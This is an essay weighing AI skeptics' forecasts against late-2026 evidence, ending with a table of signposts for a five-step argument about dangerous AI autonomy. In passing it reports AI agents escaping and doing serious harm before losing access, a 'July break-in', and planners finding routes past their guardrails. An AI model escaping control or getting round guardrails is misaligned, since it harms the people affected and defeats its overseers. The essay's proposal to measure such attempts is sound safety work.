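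AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such progress in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium problem, though nobody had formally validated the solution when Todd wrote. This is among the clearest cases of events moving sharply towards a forecast that a skeptic had dismissed.

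By 4 September, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and found that only one had come true, the forecast that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Sam Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any person by the end of that year. Marcus had disputed Musk's forecast when it was made, and his *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* relays an investor's offer to raise the stake to that sum.

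Five predictions are too few to give a reliable rate, and the site picks the most publicized ones. The failed predictions also concern jobs or intelligence in general, whereas Todd mostly scored predictions about benchmarks and revenue. His rule of thumb is that whatever AI company leaders expect in six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. So the record favours the skeptics' critics on what models can do in tests, but gives the skeptics more support on how quickly those abilities change ordinary work.

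In February 2026, the *AI 2027* forecasters put progress at about two-thirds of the pace in their scenario and moved their forecast of AGI to between 2029 and 2032, Observer reports. Todd, citing their figures, puts the pace at 70% to 90% of the scenario's. At two-thirds of the pace, a development that the scenario placed two years ahead takes three. That is a real error in the forecast, but a one-year delay gives little support to skeptics who think AGI is decades away.

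### Milestones set by the laboratories

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In October its agents completed about a third of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, so the target is still some way off. Meeting it would be stronger evidence than missing it. If skeptics give the target a 5% chance and optimists 40%, success would shift the odds eight to one against the skeptics, while failure would shift them only about 1.6 to one in their favour. These estimates hold only if outsiders judge whether OpenAI has met the target. Researchers could, for example, review papers by agents and by people without knowing which were which.

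Anthropic's standard is a sustained doubling of the speed of its research. METR's November estimate was close to a doubling on well-specified tasks, so whether the standard is met may depend on how long the gain has to last. If part of the gain came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, as Naam argues, it should fade, and another year of scores would show whether it had.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of his July conference talk, Narayanan said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He did not say how large an acceleration would count. If a doubling is enough, METR may already have observed one. If he means a jump that more chips and staff could not explain, the evidence is still inconclusive.

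### Signposts for each step

The table lists observations for each of the five steps of the skeptical argument, in order. The dates are suggestions, chosen so that each observation could fail to appear by then. A dagger (†) marks an observation that both sides would cite as support for their view.

| Step of the argument | Would count for the skeptics | Would count against them | Position in early December 2026 |
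|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous autonomy requires the missing abilities | Through 2028, agents that escape lose their access within days† | An agent with fixed weights holds computers or money for months while people try to remove it | OpenAI's July agents did serious harm but lost their access to Hugging Face within days |
| 2. Present systems lack them | At the end of 2027, agents on sale still gain little skill from six months in the same job | A released product gains lasting skills from its own work and keeps its old ones† | Notes help with facts; no published method does this for a frontier model |
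| 3. More training of the same kind will not supply them | Scores on tests with room to rise stay flat for a year while spending grows | By the end of 2028, reviewers who do not know the source accept agents' open-ended research as often as people's | Scores on checkable tasks are rising fast; researchers rejected both papers in the one small trial |
| 4. The methods that would supply them are far off | World-model systems still handle only narrow control tasks in 2030 | A world-model system outperforms LLM agents on unfamiliar work before 2029† | LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 work on narrow tasks |
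| 5. Engineers can make the new systems safe | Outside testers fail to get a capable planner past its guardrails | Planners find workarounds more often as they become more capable | No safety violation in 288 simulated parking runs |

The flat scores in the third row are easy to misread because a model that scores 100% on a test cannot improve on it. The test needs tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement. The slowdown also has to be larger than some critics already expect. Even the slowest of METR's three trends multiplies the time horizon by about 3.6 in a year, so a horizon that failed to double in a year would surprise those critics.

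For a slowdown to support the skeptics, spending also has to keep rising, because a slowdown after a financial crash might only show that the money ran out. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a wager between Remmelt and Marcus (evidently a different Marcus) on whether such a crash will happen by the end of 2026. One criterion is that quarterly data-centre revenue at the chip maker Nvidia falls below $8.5 billion. Remmelt gave a crash about a 25% chance and Marcus about 4%, though both expected AI to develop more gradually than in the most aggressive scenarios. People who agree about the technology can therefore give very different odds of a crash, and a crash would be weak evidence about the methods themselves.

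A benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley provides a baseline for open-ended work. It uses assignments from working professionals to test predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Leading systems completed about one in four assignments, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*. A rise to three in four by the end of 2027 would weaken the skeptics' case, but less than favourable blind reviews of agents' research would, because a benchmark can only include tasks that somebody can grade.

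Lasting learning is marked with a dagger because the two sides would argue over where it came from. If an LLM company adds it to a chatbot, the skeptics' critics will say that the current paradigm supplied it, and Sutton could answer that the company had finally adopted what he recommended. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Sutton's target, a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. He considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas he and his colleagues already have. If he is right, his criticism of LLMs is a reason to expect the missing ability sooner, which weakens the fourth step.

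A world-model system that overtook LLM agents would also both support and undercut the skeptics. It would vindicate LeCun's diagnosis of LLMs, but it would end the delay that made the diagnosis reassuring. Both sides already cite the July break-in as evidence.

Waiting for the observations against the first and fifth steps would be dangerous, since the clearest of them is an agent that people cannot remove. Laboratories can look for weaker evidence of the same kind in simulations. They could publish how often each new model tries to leave its test environment, whether or not it succeeds, and how often a planner with guardrails finds a route its designers did not foresee. If those rates fell from one generation to the next while abilities rose, the skeptics would have evidence for their most important claim before anyone released the system.
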